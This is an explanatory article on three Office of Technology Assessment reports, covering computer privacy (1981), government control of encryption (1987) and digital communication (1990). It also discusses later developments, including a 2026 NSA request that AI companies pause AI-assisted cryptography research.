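# Office of Technology Assessment reports on computing, information technology and privacy

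## What was the Office of Technology Assessment, and what did it say about computers in 1981?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an agency of the United States Congress that studied science and technology for its members from 1974 to 1995. Congress created it through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, and a board of twelve legislators, six from each party, oversaw it. OTA produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to polygraphs. Many dealt with computers and communication, including three published between 1981 and 1990 on nationwide computer systems, encryption, and the future of communication.

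According to CSRL's *What is the OTA?*, the chair of any congressional committee could request a study, as could the Board, or the director in consultation with the Board. A staff of about 200 did the research and writing. OTA also hired contractors for data analysis and case studies, and convened an advisory panel of experts and interested parties for each major study, according to Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*. Drafts then went to outside reviewers and to the Board, which sometimes objected for political reasons but very rarely stopped a report, according to LegBranch's *How Did the Reports of OTA, the Congressional Research Service* (2016).

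After its first assessment, OTA made no recommendations. It gave Congress policy options, which described possible courses of action and their consequences. According to Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, OTA aimed to inform the debate but stay out of disputes over values.

OTA closed on September 29, 1995 (Office of Technology Assessment, *The OTA Legacy*), after a new Republican majority cut off its funding. Congress never repealed the 1972 act (Foundation for American Innovation, *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*), so the agency still exists in law. Since 2002, Congress has instead built up technology assessment inside its audit agency (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, 2020).

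### The 1981 report

The earliest of the three reports is the Office of Technology Assessment's *Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981). It grew out of narrower requests. In 1976 the House Ways and Means Committee asked OTA to examine a computer system that the Internal Revenue Service wanted for tax records, and in 1977 the House Judiciary Committee asked about the FBI's national crime database. Broader letters followed, and in October 1978 OTA began one large assessment at the request of the Judiciary Committees of both chambers and the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service.

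OTA split the study up because staff and advisers concluded that they could judge a system's effects only in its own legal and social setting. It wrote separate studies of criminal records, electronic mail and electronic funds transfer, and kept the 1981 volume as an overview. The volume's policy chapters are short essays, which the staff wrote with help from a panel that included Paul Baran, an inventor of the method computer networks use to share lines, and Alan Westin, who wrote the 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom*.

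OTA defined a national information system as one that spans several states, is organized by a government or private body to collect, store, manipulate and distribute information about people or institutions, and depends significantly on computers. Examples included the FBI's National Crime Information Center, Fedwire (the Federal Reserve's network for transferring funds), airline reservation systems, credit card authorization and air traffic control. OTA included home computers only where a service such as The Source linked them into a larger network. Cheap hardware made these systems practical. On comparable IBM machines, the cost of 100,000 calculations had fallen from $1.26 in 1952 to a quarter of a cent in 1980.

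OTA counted fourteen areas of law that touched these systems, from copyright to antitrust, and saw little appetite in Washington for a single information policy. What it offered was a way of sorting the issues into four levels:

- **System level:** the design and running of a particular system, including its security, cost and reliability.
- **Information level:** the handling of data, whatever the machine, including recordkeeping, freedom of information and copyright.
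- **Secondary policy impacts:** older problems that computers enlarge or alter, such as surveillance or the balance between federal and state power.
- **Long-term societal effects:** changes too slow or diffuse for any current bill, such as how people come to think about privacy or about their own intelligence.

Privacy appears at three of the four levels, as recordkeeping, surveillance and a social attitude, so a law on recordkeeping settles only part of the issue.

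At the information level, OTA distinguished three kinds of value. Information has commercial value to those who sell it, private value to those who want to keep it to themselves, and public value to a society that depends on open discussion. Most laws protect one of these values, and conflicts arise between laws that protect different ones. For example, government files on property transfers or licenses had long been open to the public in theory, but few people saw them because searching paper records took so much work. Computers remove that work, so the people named in the files lose a protection that was never written into law, even though the law on access hasn't changed. Similarly, a company that sells information competes with the public library that gives it away, and a seller of mailing lists profits from details that the people listed may regard as their own.

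### The privacy argument

The American privacy rules of the 1970s assumed that a person gave an organization personal details in exchange for some benefit, and that this exchange placed obligations on the organization. OTA argued that this assumption was becoming outdated, because people would increasingly encounter systems that collected information about them without their knowledge or consent. A checkout terminal records what a customer bought, where, and exactly when, and the store might keep that record or sell it. A lock that reads magnetic cards logs who went where in a building. Firms that compile mailing lists buy and exchange their contents without the knowledge of the people listed.

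It is hard to say what the recordkeeper owes where there was no exchange. OTA found very few laws on who owns such information or what its holder may do with it. It also thought two protections in the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal agencies' records, were weak.

One is the rule that an agency may collect only data "relevant" to its purpose. The Privacy Protection Study Commission, a federal body that reviewed the Act in 1977, had found that collection fell slightly after the Act passed. OTA regarded this as a one-time drop. Relevance is difficult to enforce, agencies had shown little inclination to clear out old files, and cheaper storage was removing the last practical reason to do so. OTA cited a dispute in which the Department of Labor, investigating possible hiring discrimination, asked the insurer Prudential for its complete personnel records, which were on magnetic tape. OTA observed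 that the department probably would not have asked for everything if the records had been on paper, because somebody would have had to read them. Computers made the sweeping request easy, but they could also have produced a tape with only the pertinent items.

The other protection limits secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the one for which an agency collected the data. With some exceptions, an agency may pass data on only for a "compatible" purpose. The commission had found this rule fairly ineffective too, because agencies could interpret "compatible" in different ways. OTA argued that the rule would do little even if Congress defined compatibility clearly and extended the rule to private companies, because it depends on the person having agreed to a purpose at the outset. A firm that builds a profile from public records can reply, usually correctly, that everything in it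 was already public. OTA thought the dispute might then come down to whether a compilation of public facts, plus the statistical inferences one can draw from them, could itself become an intolerable invasion of privacy, but it did not answer that question.

The analysis of the rules is strong, but its factual support is thinner. OTA relied on the commission's findings and press reports, and did not survey recordkeepers for this volume. It also went further than the commission on mailing lists, which the commission had seen as a minor concern. OTA pointed out that a political list might hold a person's religion, income, charitable gifts and memberships, all used to predict whom they would support, and it compared such a list to a political dossier.

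The courts offered limited help. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court had ruled that a customer's bank records belong to the bank, partly because using a bank account is voluntary. OTA doubted that such use could be called voluntary for much longer if the alternative was to go without services that a comfortable life requires. Congress had responded to *Miller* in 1978 with a law that covered only bank records.

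### One privacy law or many

European countries were adopting general laws to cover all systems that held personal data, public or private. The United States had chosen to legislate sector by sector, and OTA explained why. A single law would have to suit both a large insurance company and a corner drugstore, and it might create a new regulator involved in most of American life. As a warning, OTA cited Sweden, whose licensing board for data banks had 20,000 applications to process in its first year.

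The sectoral approach also had drawbacks. Congress would face a long series of bills, handled by different committees, and could end up with contradictory rules. A business active in several sectors might have to obey all of them, while another might not be covered by any. OTA normally avoided making recommendations, but it came close to one when it said that Congress needed careful coordination and a set of guiding principles.

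The United States also risked becoming the "odd man out" abroad. Other developed countries were aligning their privacy laws so that data could cross borders, and a country with neither a general privacy law nor a central authority would have trouble joining them. American officials tended to see European privacy law as disguised protection for European computer firms. Some Europeans replied that their concern was how totalitarian governments had used files.

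OTA correctly foresaw that Congress would keep legislating on privacy by sector. It passed laws covering video rentals in 1988, health records in 1996, children's data online in 1998 and financial firms in 1999. A general privacy bill cleared a House committee in 2022 but went no further, and a successor failed in 2024. At the start of 2026 the country still had no general federal law, though about twenty states had passed broad privacy laws.

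The trouble abroad also arrived. In 1995 the European Union restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and transfers to the United States have depended on special arrangements ever since. The EU's Court of Justice struck down one agreement in 2015 and its replacement in 2020. A third, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and an appeal was pending as 2026 began. Data kept crossing the Atlantic throughout, under standard contracts when no agreement was in force, so differing from other countries on privacy has so far brought the United States legal uncertainty but not the loss of the trade.

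### Dependence, built-in bias and prediction

OTA thought new technology was changing the nature of risk. A computer system would usually fail less often than whatever it replaced, but a failure could do far more damage, particularly once systems depended on one another. OTA's example was the blackout of 1965, when a power grid failed and much of the Northeast went dark.

A more instructive case came from the ARPANET, the Defense Department's experimental computer network. Its designers had assumed that parts would break, and had written traffic-control software to confine each fault to the machine where it began. Then the control software itself failed. Bad data in one processor spread to the rest and traffic stopped. The data could spread because the machines had to exchange such data in normal operation to keep track of the network's condition. OTA still judged that a distributed system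 could often be much more reliable than a centralized one of the same size, because it has a chance of surviving local failures. But it doubted that anyone could calculate the odds of failure, because serious failures were rare, each system was unique, and the worst breakdowns tended to come from unusual combinations of faults.

OTA warned that a fault in an automated market could ruin banks or brokerage houses within minutes, before anyone noticed. In August 2012 faulty trading software cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and the firm survived only because investors rescued it. OTA was too confident about the telephone network, which it offered as an example of safety through redundancy because it had many switching centers and parallel lines. In January 1990 a software error spread from switch to switch through AT&T's long-distance network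 and disrupted it for about nine hours. Having many switches gave little protection because they ran the same program.

OTA was also concerned about lock-in. It wanted Congress to consider whether society could still abandon a system that turned out badly, and whether people who distrusted a new system would have an alternative. It was cautious about remedies, noting that regulation was out of favor, liability law developed slowly and varied by state, and insurers would attend only to their clients' losses.

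OTA also warned about large programs that were beginning to "mass produce" decisions about individuals' health benefits, student loans and tax returns. Such a program might quickly process the cases it recognized as normal and reject the unusual ones. The bias would be in the code, where neither the operators nor the agency's administrators could see it. OTA expected that if people suffered enough delay and error, they would challenge the program's definition of "normal" as a denial of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud, and some of them sued the state on due-process grounds.

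OTA warned that people might lose rights or benefits because of what a model predicted they would do. Researchers were trying to forecast delinquency, drunken driving and violence from personal files and psychological tests, and OTA saw that lenders, insurers and employers could use the same methods. It acknowledged that such predictions weren't entirely new, since an employer who promotes a good worker is also making one. Its hard case was a person whom a model identifies as a likely bank robber. Nobody could imprison that person because of the prediction, but it was less clear whether the police could watch them more closely or an employer could refuse them a job. OTA left it to the courts and Congress to decide where to draw the line, and added that the question would be hardest if the models worked against groups that had already suffered discrimination.

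### The technical forecasts

These statements are undated warnings about what could go wrong. A lack of later examples can't refute a warning, and a single example is enough to make it look wise. A dated forecast is riskier because readers can later check whether the event happened by the stated time. OTA made several dated forecasts in 1981, along with looser expectations that readers can check only roughly.

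The clearest prediction was that by the end of the 1980s most computers, even small ones, would be connected to a network at least part of the time. This was too early, at least for home computers. Commerce Department surveys in 1994 found a computer in about 24 percent of American households, but a modem, the device then needed to go online by telephone, in only about 11 percent. More than half of the homes with a computer therefore had no modem four years after the predicted date. Offices were better connected, so the prediction was probably closer for computers as a whole.

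OTA's forecast for speed was better. The largest processors of 1981 performed about 100 million operations per second, and OTA expected a billion by 1990. The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 had a peak rate of nearly two billion arithmetic operations per second, spread over four processors. Counted in operations, the forecast came true five years early. However, OTA wrote "operations" in one passage and "instructions" in another, and a single instruction on a machine like the Cray-2 can start many operations.

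OTA reported that "some experts" expected a voice-driven typewriter to be on sale before the decade ended. They were nearly right. Dragon Systems brought out DragonDictate in 1990, at about $9,000, but its users had to pause after every word. OTA was more cautious about the recognition of continuous speech, which it described as laboratory work. The best system understood 91 percent of sentences from a vocabulary of 1,011 words, and OTA expected no large commercial product soon. Dragon's program for continuous dictation went on sale in 1997.

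OTA thought bubble memory might in the long term become the technology of choice for intermediate storage, between a computer's fast working memory and its slow archives. Bubble memory stores data as tiny magnetic regions moving along a track. Texas Instruments, Rockwell and National Semiconductor all gave up on it in 1981, the year the report came out. OTA was firmer, and correct, in saying that magnetic disks would remain the most important technology for this kind of storage through the 1980s.

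OTA was also right about fingerprints. Readers cost over $50,000, and OTA expected them to stay in police work and high-security sites for the near future. Fingerprints became an everyday way to prove identity only after Apple built a reader into the iPhone in 2013. OTA calculated that a print would fit into fewer than 100 characters and that existing equipment could easily store the prints of everyone in the United States, so the obstacle was the cost of the sensor rather than storage.

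This record is partly due to the OTA staff's decision to concentrate on technology that users were likely to have, and to give less attention to experimental devices. The staff also expected software to limit progress, because programming was still slow, expensive human labor while hardware grew cheaper every year.

That belief shaped OTA's longest-range judgment. Some researchers imagined that a user would one day describe a problem in something close to the ordinary language of engineering, law or medicine, and the computer would write its own program. OTA placed the full development of such systems "far in the future" because human language is ambiguous and computer language is rigid. That judgment held for about forty years, until OpenAI released Codex in 2021, which turned everyday English instructions into short working programs. By 2026 people routinely had language models write and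 test whole applications from a description.

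## What did it say about encryption and who should control it?

OTA's 1981 report noted a dispute, dating from around 1980, between American academics and the National Security Agency (NSA) over research on cryptography, the study of secret codes. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government. Its director feared that open publication would teach other countries to write codes the agency couldn't break. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The government had briefly put an invention of his under a secrecy order in 1978.

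By then civilians, as well as soldiers and diplomats, needed good codes. A 1981 contractor report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed to electronic payments, trade secrets and confidential records, but said that meeting these civilian needs might jeopardize some national security practices. Most American expertise in cryptography was inside the NSA, which had reason to keep it there. The central question of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987) is whether such an agency should also protect banks and civilian departments.

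OTA's advisory panel included a chief scientist from the NSA and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union. The staff used only unclassified material and acknowledged that this hindered the analysis. They could describe the danger to American intelligence but had no way to measure it.

### What needed protecting

Engineers had designed computer and telephone networks to withstand accidents but had paid little attention to deliberate misuse. Microwave links and cellular telephones had made eavesdropping easier, while optical fiber had made it harder. Guessing a password or picking up a mobile call took few resources. Consistently intercepting a chosen target's messages could take far more, but foreign governments had the means. OTA printed a photograph of the antennas on the roof of the Soviet embassy in Washington.

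Most businesses weren't very worried about interception. Few cases had become public, and most of those involved government messages. The available data suggested that employees with authorized access did far more damage than hackers. Banks cared most about preventing altered payments, and they wanted cheap, convenient safeguards such as passwords, audit trails and requiring two people to approve a transaction. The NSA put confidentiality first, even when that made safeguards more expensive and less convenient. This difference helps explain why some businesses resisted safeguards designed to meet the agency's requirements.

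### Secret keys

The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), a civilian agency, adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES is a published procedure for scrambling data with a secret key. The sender uses the key to encrypt a message, and the recipient uses the same key to decrypt it. Because the procedure is public, the protection depends on keeping the key secret and on having too many possible keys for an attacker to try.

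A DES key is a string of 56 ones and zeros, so there are 2 to the power 56 possible keys, or about 72 million billion. Trying them all would take about 2,300 years at a million keys a second, or about nine days at 90 billion a second. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine of roughly the faster speed for less than $250,000. In July 1998 it found a DES key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities.

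According to OTA, researchers at NBS and the NSA had expected DES to remain useful until the late 1990s. But its short key had aroused suspicion from the start. IBM, which designed DES, had earlier built a cipher with a 128-bit key. On the NSA's advice, IBM shortened the key to 56 bits and changed the tables that substitute one group of bits for another. It also withheld some of its design criteria at the agency's request. Critics wondered whether the NSA had built in a secret way to read messages encrypted with DES. In 1978, a Senate committee's classified inquiry found that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but outsiders had no way to check.

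In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new method of attacking ciphers, which DES resisted unusually well. An IBM designer confirmed in 1994 that the team had known of the method and chosen the tables to withstand it. The changes to the tables had therefore strengthened DES, although the shorter key weakened it.

DES can also authenticate a message, or show that nobody has altered it on the way. The sender runs the whole message through DES in a chain, so that the final output depends on every part, and attaches a piece of that output as a code. The recipient repeats the calculation and compares the codes. The message can travel unencrypted. A thief could still record a genuine payment order and send it again, so banks add sequence numbers or dates. The method also can't settle a dispute between the two parties, because both hold the key and either could have produced the code.

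### Public keys and signatures

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption in 1976. Each person publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the secret key can read it. Strangers can therefore communicate privately without first exchanging a secret. They still need to know that a public key is genuine, since an impostor could publish one under somebody else's name.

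The best-known system is RSA, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1978. The recipient picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, n, and another number, e. The recipient then uses p and q to compute a secret number, d, such that e times d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the power e, divides by n and transmits the remainder. The recipient raises that remainder to the power d and divides by n, and the new remainder is the message.

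For example, with the primes 3 and 11, n is 33, e can be 3 and d can be 7. The message 4 becomes 31, because 4 cubed is 64, and dividing 64 by 33 leaves a remainder of 31. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

A digital signature uses the keys the other way round. The sender applies the secret key to the message, and anyone can check the result with the public key. Since only the sender holds the secret key, the recipient can't have forged the signature and the sender can't plausibly deny it. OTA expected such methods to provide an electronic equivalent of signed contracts, which they now do.

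RSA's security depends on the difficulty of finding the primes p and q from their product n. This is easy when n is 33, but keys in 1987 had 200 digits or more. OTA cited an estimate that special parallel hardware would need 860,000 years to factor a 200-digit number, but cautioned that advances in theory and in chips could make such estimates obsolete. In 2005, mathematicians factored a 200-digit number from a public challenge, and common RSA keys now have 617 digits.

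Longer keys don't help much if somebody finds a mathematical shortcut. The "trapdoor knapsack" cipher hid a message in a puzzle about which weights add up to a given total. Experts thought it practically unbreakable, and one of its inventors, Ralph Merkle, challenged others to break it. Shamir found a shortcut in 1982, and soon afterward Adleman used it to break an example on an Apple II home computer.

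### Who should be in charge

A 1965 law made NBS responsible for setting standards for government computers. In 1984 a presidential directive, NSDD-145, gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government information that was sensitive but unclassified. An October 1986 policy defined "sensitive" so broadly that it could cover agricultural, financial or industrial information if its loss might harm any federal interest. Officials also wanted to limit foreign access to commercial databases. Scientists, businesses and civil liberties groups protested, and the administration withdrew the 1986 policy during congressional hearings in 1987.

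The NSA had announced that from 1988 it would stop certifying DES products for government use. It would instead supply its own secret designs, sealed in tamper-proof devices. Companies feared restrictions on where they could use the equipment, and some feared that the NSA could listen in.

The case for NSA leadership was serious. The agency was the country's undisputed technical leader in encryption. NBS had about ten professionals working on computer security standards, while the NSA's computer security center alone had some 300 staff. Some American intelligence operations depended on weak foreign codes, and good commercial encryption products would spread abroad. A single agency in control could limit that risk and also give American businesses strong protection sooner than they might develop it themselves.

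The case for civilian control started from the NSA's conflict of interest. The agency might never release an invention that was useful to society if it could harm intelligence gathering. There was an obvious need for a federal public-key standard, and OTA attributed the lack of one to this conflict. Outsiders couldn't test secret designs, which would also discourage private firms from inventing their own. American restrictions might achieve little, since European and Japanese researchers were working on the same problems.

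OTA set out three options for Congress:

- **Option 1:** put the NSA in charge of safeguards for all government information, unclassified as well as classified.
- **Option 2:** keep the existing arrangement, in which the NSA led in practice and NBS had overlapping legal duties.
- **Option 3:** give defense needs to the NSA and civilian needs to NBS. The government could then either support private groups in writing standards or leave civilian safeguards to the market.

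Option 1 would protect intelligence gathering the most, but would probably stifle private innovation. Option 2 would probably stifle it too, and would leave the confusion in place. Option 3 would separate military from civilian matters, but at greater risk to intelligence gathering. OTA concluded that no option met every goal, though its analysis leaned toward the third. It found the arguments for a central NSA role "less convincing" than before, and thought that an agency with the NSA's interests would struggle to weigh them against everyone else's.

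### What Congress did, and what followed

Congress chose a version of option 3 in the Computer Security Act of 1987, but OTA can take little credit, because the House had passed the bill in June, four months before the report came out. The Senate passed it in December, and President Reagan signed it in January 1988. The act made NBS, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later that year, responsible for security standards for unclassified federal systems, with technical advice from the NSA. OTA had pointed out that the bill provided no support for unclassified research that it thought might do more than anything else to reduce dependence on the government. NBS renewed DES in 1988, so banks could keep using it.

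The NSA remained influential. In 1989 it signed an agreement with NIST on how the two would work together. In a 1994 report, *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, OTA judged that this agreement seemed to give the NSA more authority than Congress had intended. That year NIST finally adopted a digital signature standard, designed by the NSA, that could sign messages but not encrypt them.

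In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Reason's *Hide and Peek* (1993) objected that the government would let people lock up their secrets only if it kept a key. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the key-holding system while still using the cipher. Few people bought the device, and the plan had failed by 1996. Meanwhile, participants at an OTA workshop for a 1995 update had complained about export controls and about secrecy in making cryptography policy. The government relaxed most of the export controls in 2000.

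Both sides' fears in 1987 had some basis. Strong encryption spread around the world, as the NSA had expected. Civilian critics had reason to distrust the agency's help with standards. In 2013, leaked documents indicated that the NSA had placed a weakness in a NIST-approved method for generating random numbers, and NIST withdrew the method. OTA was also perceptive in suggesting, six years before the Clipper proposal, that good, cheap safeguards might be in use worldwide within a decade and that official concern might then shift to criminals who used them.

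### The pause of 2026

The question of whether to restrain cryptography research returned in December 2026, this time over work involving artificial intelligence. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies themselves had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

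In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the government's newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They withheld their methods and did not mention a pause. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described AI-assisted attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the standard that replaced DES.

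The NSA began with a request, as it had in 1980, and critics doubted that American restraint would stop research elsewhere. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, the security expert Christopher Soghoian called a monopoly over mathematics impossible. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

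The concern in 2026 is that foreigners will learn to break codes that Americans rely on, whereas in 1980 the NSA worried that they would learn to make strong ones. The restraint also goes further than the 1981 scheme, under which scholars could do their research and were asked only to show their papers. Reuters' sources said Google had also paused its work, and that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive research and a first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these rules would be binding.

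## What did it expect digital communication to change?

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran almost the whole American telephone system. The Justice Department sued it in 1974 for monopolizing the industry, and under the settlement AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984. Seven regional companies took them over but could not sell long-distance or information services or manufacture equipment. Federal regulators were also leaving more decisions to the market. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for a broad study of how new communication technology would affect society, which OTA published as *Critical Connections* in 1990.

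OTA began work in September 1986 and soon tried out one of the new media, Usenet, an early network of discussion groups used mainly at universities and technology companies. In February 1987, OTA analyst Koch sent draft questions to a group that discussed computers and society (Koch, 1987, *Communications Systems for an Information Age*). She asked how people communicate in everyday life, what they would need in ten years, and what communication would look like in fifty. She said she wasn't comfortable with some of her categories and wanted better ones.

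The post gave September 1988 as the delivery date. It was about the study that OTA published in 1990, about sixteen months late. Koch and Linda Garcia, whom she named as project director, are both on the 1990 staff list, and the report cites a contractor's paper from December 1986 under the study's original title.

### Who gets to communicate

Researchers usually described communication with a model that Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver published in 1949, in which a sender transmits a message through a channel to a receiver. OTA thought this model was a poor guide to policy because it focuses on whether a message arrives intact rather than on who gets to send one, on what terms and with what effect. The model also assumes an orderly sequence, but on a computer bulletin board it is hard to tell senders from receivers. OTA instead defined communication as the process by which people formulate,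 exchange and interpret messages.

It then described a cycle in which technology and society affect each other. New technology and social forces, such as economic trends or a war, together create possibilities. A possibility can help one person and harm another. Cheaper production, for example, lets a newcomer into a market and shrinks an established firm's share. People with authority or money decide which possibilities become real, and their decisions change the communication system, which starts the cycle again.

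Because of this framework, OTA did not treat any outcome as inevitable, and it made most of the report's expectations conditional on the rules that Congress, regulators and companies would adopt. Those expectations are therefore harder to judge right or wrong than the 1981 forecasts, which gave dates.

### Business, politics, culture and the individual

In business, OTA expected networks to let companies coordinate distant operations and respond faster. The elevator company Otis had replaced the repair records kept in about 100 local offices with a central system. Operators entered each complaint into a computer and dispatched a mechanic, and engineers could search the records for recurring faults. Under the old arrangement, a problem had to pass through up to five levels of management before it was solved.

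OTA expected digital communication to harm those who couldn't afford such systems. Large companies were building private networks, which small ones could rarely pay for. If enough large customers left the public network, it would have less money to modernize, and everyone who still depended on it would suffer. Managers and clerks were at risk too, since computers could pass information along without them. A General Motors parts plant in Michigan had dismissed a quarter of its middle managers, and its hourly workers now kept track of their own time.

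OTA's most prescient business passage, on shopping, described advertising on Prodigy, a new online service for home computers. Short teasers would appear beside other material, but only to users whose stored profiles matched the advertiser's target. The advertiser could pay by the number of people who opened the full advertisement. Google adopted payment by the click for its search advertisements in 2002, and both Google and Facebook grew rich by matching advertisements to users.

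OTA also expected shoppers to depend less on local stores and more on the media companies that controlled the "pipelines" into the home. Online sales grew to about 16 percent of American retail sales in 2024. Shoppers did come to depend on a few large companies, though the largest, Amazon, doesn't own the lines into their homes.

In politics, the hope was that citizens would participate more directly by questioning officials, finding people who shared their views, forming interest groups and raising money. Viewers of C-SPAN, a cable channel that covers Congress, could already telephone its guests in Washington. OTA weighed these benefits against fears that officials would monitor what people said online and that messages aimed at narrow groups would fragment the public. Its own main worry was that political parties and the traditional press were losing ground as gatekeepers to consultants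 and information vendors, who were guided more by market criteria. It worried that selling access to an audience would turn economic inequality into political inequality.

Later events support the expected gain more clearly than the expected fragmentation. Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign raised about $500 million online, much of it in small donations. Social media sort people by political outlook, but when researchers working with Meta altered what volunteers saw on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 election, their political attitudes hardly changed.

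Cheap, widely available tools could let many more people create and distribute their own cultural work, but OTA doubted that this would happen by itself. Additional channels had not necessarily brought more varied or better programs in recent years, because the economic relationships among producers and distributors determine what gets made. Ownership was also becoming more concentrated. The German company Bertelsmann, for example, had bought both RCA Records and the publisher Doubleday.

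OTA therefore thought that many of the cultural opportunities would be missed unless the government became more involved or the structure of the industry changed. The industry's structure did change. YouTube, founded in 2005, let anyone publish video without persuading a broadcaster to carry it, and by 2019 its users were uploading more than 500 hours of video every minute.

OTA expected individuals to gain independence and companionship but lose some privacy. People were already using bulletin boards to solve problems, find others in a similar situation and overcome loneliness. To show the risk to privacy, OTA reprinted a magazine's illustration of an imaginary consumer who applies for a loan. The credit bureau combines his file with data from governments and insurers and sells his profile to marketers for about ten cents. One buyer notes his salary and offers him replacement windows, and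 another pursues him for an old student loan. OTA had described this problem of secondary use in 1981.

### Standards and the network that won

The final part of the report covers five policy problems that had become harder to manage: unequal access, the security and survival of networks, interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together), modernization, and divided authority. In 1985 a computer fault forced the Bank of New York to borrow $24 billion from the Federal Reserve. Presidential boards had recommended a central agency for communication policy in 1951 and again in 1968, but the country still had none.

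OTA argued that Congress should first decide whether to treat communication as a commodity, a means to economic growth, or a basic social service. Each view led to different policies.

Interoperability had been simple while AT&T provided the whole telephone network. Now many companies had to agree. Common standards would let more people connect and would provide alternative routes when part of a network failed. They would also give intruders more ways in, and could lock users into a technology before a better one arrived. OTA set out five strategies for Congress:

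- **Research:** pay for better evidence on when standards are worthwhile.
- **Markets:** let one product become the standard, or let companies sell "gateways" that translate between systems.
- **Assistance:** help the parties to reach agreement, for example by making it cheaper to take part.
- **Incentives:** reward a particular standard, for example through government purchasing.
- **Mandates:** require an entire industry to adopt one standard.

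OTA sometimes overestimated the need for agreement on technical standards. It thought a nationwide cellular telephone network would be difficult or impossible without it. American companies adopted incompatible digital systems in the 1990s but still built national networks, partly because their telephones could fall back on a shared, older analog standard.

The government was already trying the fourth strategy on computer networks. From August 1990 it required federal agencies to buy products that followed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards designed by international committees. The main alternative was TCP/IP, the set of rules the Internet uses. OTA reprinted a trade magazine's judgment that TCP/IP was spreading rapidly in both business and government, and that users would keep it for at least several years, until OSI matured. OSI never displaced TCP/IP, and the government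 dropped the requirement in 1995.

The report's survey of technology covers the Internet's forerunners only briefly. OTA described the ARPANET as the first of a series of networks built for particular groups of researchers. Federal agencies had followed it with others, including NSFNET, which served scientists through the National Science Foundation. Academic and industry users outside those programs had developed BITNET and Usenet for themselves. OTA observed that the telephone and electronics industries had supplied equipment for these networks but had neither invented nor promoted them. It also thought that perhaps the most important thing about networks was that they could find people with similar interests and bring them together, much as social media later did.

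The survey gave much more attention to the telephone companies' plans. Their main hope was the Integrated Services Digital Network (ISDN), a single digital system for voice, data and eventually video. OTA was cautious because only about 70 large customers were using or testing ISDN, its benefits were unproven, and big companies might have found something else by the time a fast version arrived. In the end, ISDN reached few American homes.

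OTA also correctly expected that optical fiber would not reach existing homes on a large scale for a number of years, because installation was expensive and cable television and videocassettes already supplied the video that people wanted. Large-scale construction began around 2005, and by 2024 fiber ran past more than half of American homes. OTA thought that fiber, once installed, could deliver films on demand, like a "video jukebox." It expected telephone and cable companies to compete to carry electronic shopping, and they later became the main rivals in selling home Internet service.

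Nobody outside CERN, the European physics laboratory, could have been expected to describe the web in January 1990. Tim Berners-Lee had proposed it there in an internal memo in March 1989, and he didn't write the first browser until late 1990. But the Internet was visibly growing. The number of connected computers rose from about 28,000 at the end of 1987 to about 159,000 in October 1989, and that year commercial electronic mail services began exchanging messages with the Internet. Anyone writing a survey who took this growth as seriously as the telephone companies' plans would have had reason to ask whether a research network might become the public one.

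The change then happened very fast. About 14 percent of American adults were online in 1995, half in 2000 and 95 percent in 2023. Google, founded in 1998, was handling more than five trillion searches a year by 2025. Facebook opened in 2004 and had three billion monthly users by 2023.

### Unequal access

OTA found that the changes under way would probably widen the gap between people who could use communication services well and people who couldn't. The likely losers were those the technology could help most, including the poor, the badly educated, people in remote places and struggling small businesses.

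The old telephone system had charged some customers more so that others could pay less. Competitors offered lower prices to the profitable business customers, which left less money for these subsidies. OTA pointed out that such subsidies dated from the country's early years, when Congress set postage for newspapers far below the rate for letters so that political news would reach scattered towns.

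Earlier policy had concentrated on transmission, through telephone rates or limits on how many broadcast stations one person could own. OTA thought the obstacles were shifting away from transmission, and that people would also need technical skill, equipment for producing their own material, and "navigational tools," the electronic equivalent of a telephone book or television guide, to find anything in the growing mass of information.

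Its options for Congress included:

- paying subsidies to individuals, or giving them equipment;
- funding training in the use of technology;
- repealing the rules that kept telephone companies out of cable television in their own areas;
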